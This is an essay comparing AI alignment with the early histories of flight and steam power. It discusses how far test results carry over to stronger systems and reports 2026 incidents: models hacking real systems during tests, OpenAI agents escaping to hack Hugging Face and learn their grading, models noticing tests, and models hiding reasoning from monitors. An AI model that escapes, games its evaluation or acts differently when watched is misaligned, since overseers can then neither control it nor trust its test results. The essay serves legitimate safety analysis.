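In The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, Jason Crawford draws a lesson from how the Wright brothers avoided being killed, pointing to their cautious early flights and their decision to work on control before adding an engine. Samuel Langley put power first, and his last machine crashed into the Potomac. Crawford thinks the Wrights could not have solved control without building and testing aircraft, because no theory was good enough to guide them.

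One reader of the essay thought this gave the Wrights too little credit. They could not rely on theory, and testing a powered aeroplane that nobody could control might have killed them, so they learned most of what they needed from kites, birds, tests of separate parts and a wind tunnel. The reader asked what AI's equivalent of a kite or wind tunnel would be.

AI researchers have plausible equivalents of the wind tunnel. They can study small models, examine one part of a network at a time, or run an AI in a simulated workplace where it can do no damage. But wind tunnel results are useful only if they apply to full-sized aircraft, and engineers can use the Reynolds number to judge when they do. No one has found a comparable number for judging when honest behaviour in a small AI model is a good guide to the behaviour of a large one.

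Crawford does not claim that the Wrights' approach transfers directly to AI. He notes that they were lucky because the danger of flying was obvious. Early X-ray technicians did not know their work was dangerous, and they calibrated their machines with bare hands that surgeons later had to amputate. If a dangerous AI can look safe, its developers are more like the technicians than the Wrights.

The Wrights may not have put control first. A commenter on Soares's essay points out that much of their work went into making gliders that flew better, and that they solved control only once they had a capable glider to practise on. The 1902 glider supports this, since it combined better wings with a better rudder. If AI is similar, researchers may be unable to learn how to control powerful systems until they have fairly powerful ones to study.

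### A steam engine that nobody may crash

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* answers Hubinger with a thought experiment in which someone in 1765 has to build the first steam-powered vehicle, knowing only about pumps, and will die if anything goes wrong. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built such a vehicle in 1769. He gave it no brakes, because no earlier steam machine had needed them, and is said to have driven it into a wall.

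The essay is weak as history because it skips Newcomen and treats Cugnot's vehicle as the first modern steam engine. But the brakes are a good example, because no amount of testing on pumps would have shown that an engine needed them.

The essay describes two ways AI could be fatal even if alignment is easy. In the first, developers align a model that is almost powerful enough to be dangerous, then build a stronger one. Their methods fail on the new model for reasons they could have fixed with a little tinkering, but it passes the tests that exposed its predecessor's faults, and escapes. In the second, a developer knows how to make the system safe but skips the work to stay ahead of a competitor. This closely resembles the history of steam power, in which factory boilers kept exploding for decades after engineers knew how to prevent it. The essay puts the chance of extinction at about 10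 per cent even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence.

Commenters replied that the essay showed only that such a failure was possible, not that it was likely. One argued that developers will reach superintelligence gradually, through systems much like earlier ones, so problems absent from the last few steps need not appear in the next. Another said that most alignment researchers consider the risk unacceptable, but that this is very different from thinking it is above 50 per cent.

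A simple calculation shows how much depends on a number that nobody knows. Suppose developers build 20 more generations of AI, and each has the same chance of a failure that nobody survives:

| Chance in each generation | Chance over 20 generations |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 10% | 88% |

For the total chance of disaster to pass 50 per cent, the chance in each generation has to be about 3.4 per cent. A good record so far cannot rule that out, because at 3.4 per cent developers would still get through ten generations without a disaster 71 per cent of the time. The real chance would also change as models became more powerful, and the two sides disagree about whether it would rise or fall.

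The argument therefore depends on whether people would survive the failures and whether results from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. If both are true, testing and fixing should work for AI much as it did for steam. If people can survive the failures but the results do not carry over, progress will be slow and expensive, as it was for aircraft near the speed of sound, but developers can still learn. If neither is true, developers need to predict how a system will behave before they build it. Theory helped engineers most in that situation, when they had to judge an engine or a wing that they could not test with any existing machine.

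### What happened in 2026

So far, people have survived AI failures and studied them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

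The company was slow to notice these cases. It found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed others in which the models also had internet access. It discovered the fourth case, from January, only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Early aviators did not have this problem, because aeroplane crashes were obvious.

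Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report a larger incident at OpenAI, in which hundreds of its AI agents got onto the internet and hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how a test was grading them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that the agents first escaped in May and that OpenAI gave its first public account, a partial one, at the end of July. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers mostly treat such incidents as a crisis for alignment. The two look for a position between that view and the one common in cybersecurity.

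Test results also become harder to interpret if a model can tell it is being tested. In July the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. When the institute replayed the main case for its October report, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their training may have made them safer, or only better at recognising tests.

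Cotra (2026) also argues, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that it is hard to tell from alignment scores in general whether training has improved a model or taught it to do well on the measurement. She adds that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, partly because of its experience with earlier models. This part of the argument depends on earlier results carrying over to newer models. The report lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

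Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misalignment low as of July 2026, mainly because the models could not yet do enough harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

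An aeroplane too weak to leave the ground is safe, but its record doesn't show whether its wings would hold in flight. Similarly, if current AI systems are safe because they are weak, their record is poor evidence that stronger systems will be safe. The margin of safety that comes from weakness may already be shrinking. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

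Researchers who study how AI models work internally have meanwhile become less ambitious. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a complete account of how neural networks function. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating a network's internal activity into text has gone better and now supports some of the company's monitoring. The team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, which Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

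Anthropic changed its plan partly out of urgency. Developers have often caught bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. The change is evidence that a full theory will not arrive soon, but it does not show that developers can manage without one. The teams have moved from something like Carnot's project to something like Smeaton's, and Smeaton's measurements were most reliable for machines similar to those he had tested.

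A narrower kind of theory could still help. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A theory of this process might predict, for example, that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

A simplified example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts, split evenly among different kinds of task. With ten kinds, a trick that helps in only one of them can be rewarded at most 1,000 times. With 1,000 kinds, it can be rewarded at most ten times. A strategy that helps in every task can be rewarded 10,000 times in both cases, so variety gives it a much larger advantage. If experiments confirmed a prediction like this, developers could use it before they train a new model, which is what they most need from theory. But the prediction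 concerns a tendency in training, so they could not use it to determine whether a particular model is safe.

### Where the comparison with engines breaks down

Engineers could trust a boiler's good test result as far as the test conditions matched real use, because a boiler behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected. AI developers also have to ask whether a model behaved well because it was being tested. Success is also much easier to define for an engine than for an AI model. Anyone could see whether a pump raised water, but Soares points out that a model can give excellent answers to moral questions simply because it predicts what people want to hear.

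The possible harm also differs. Accidents with steam engines and aircraft killed people, but societies survived them and engineers could change the designs. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious failure of a superintelligent AI to leave no survivors. The history of engines and aircraft can't show whether they are right, because no engine or aircraft that failed could have taken control from its builders.

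Some of the differences favour AI developers. They can copy a model, run it thousands of times in the same situation, look inside it while it works, and delete it. The UK AI Security Institute reran its test, this time telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, and attacks did not become less frequent. The Wrights could examine the broken propeller from the crash that killed Thomas Selfridge, but they could not repeat the flight with one thing changed.
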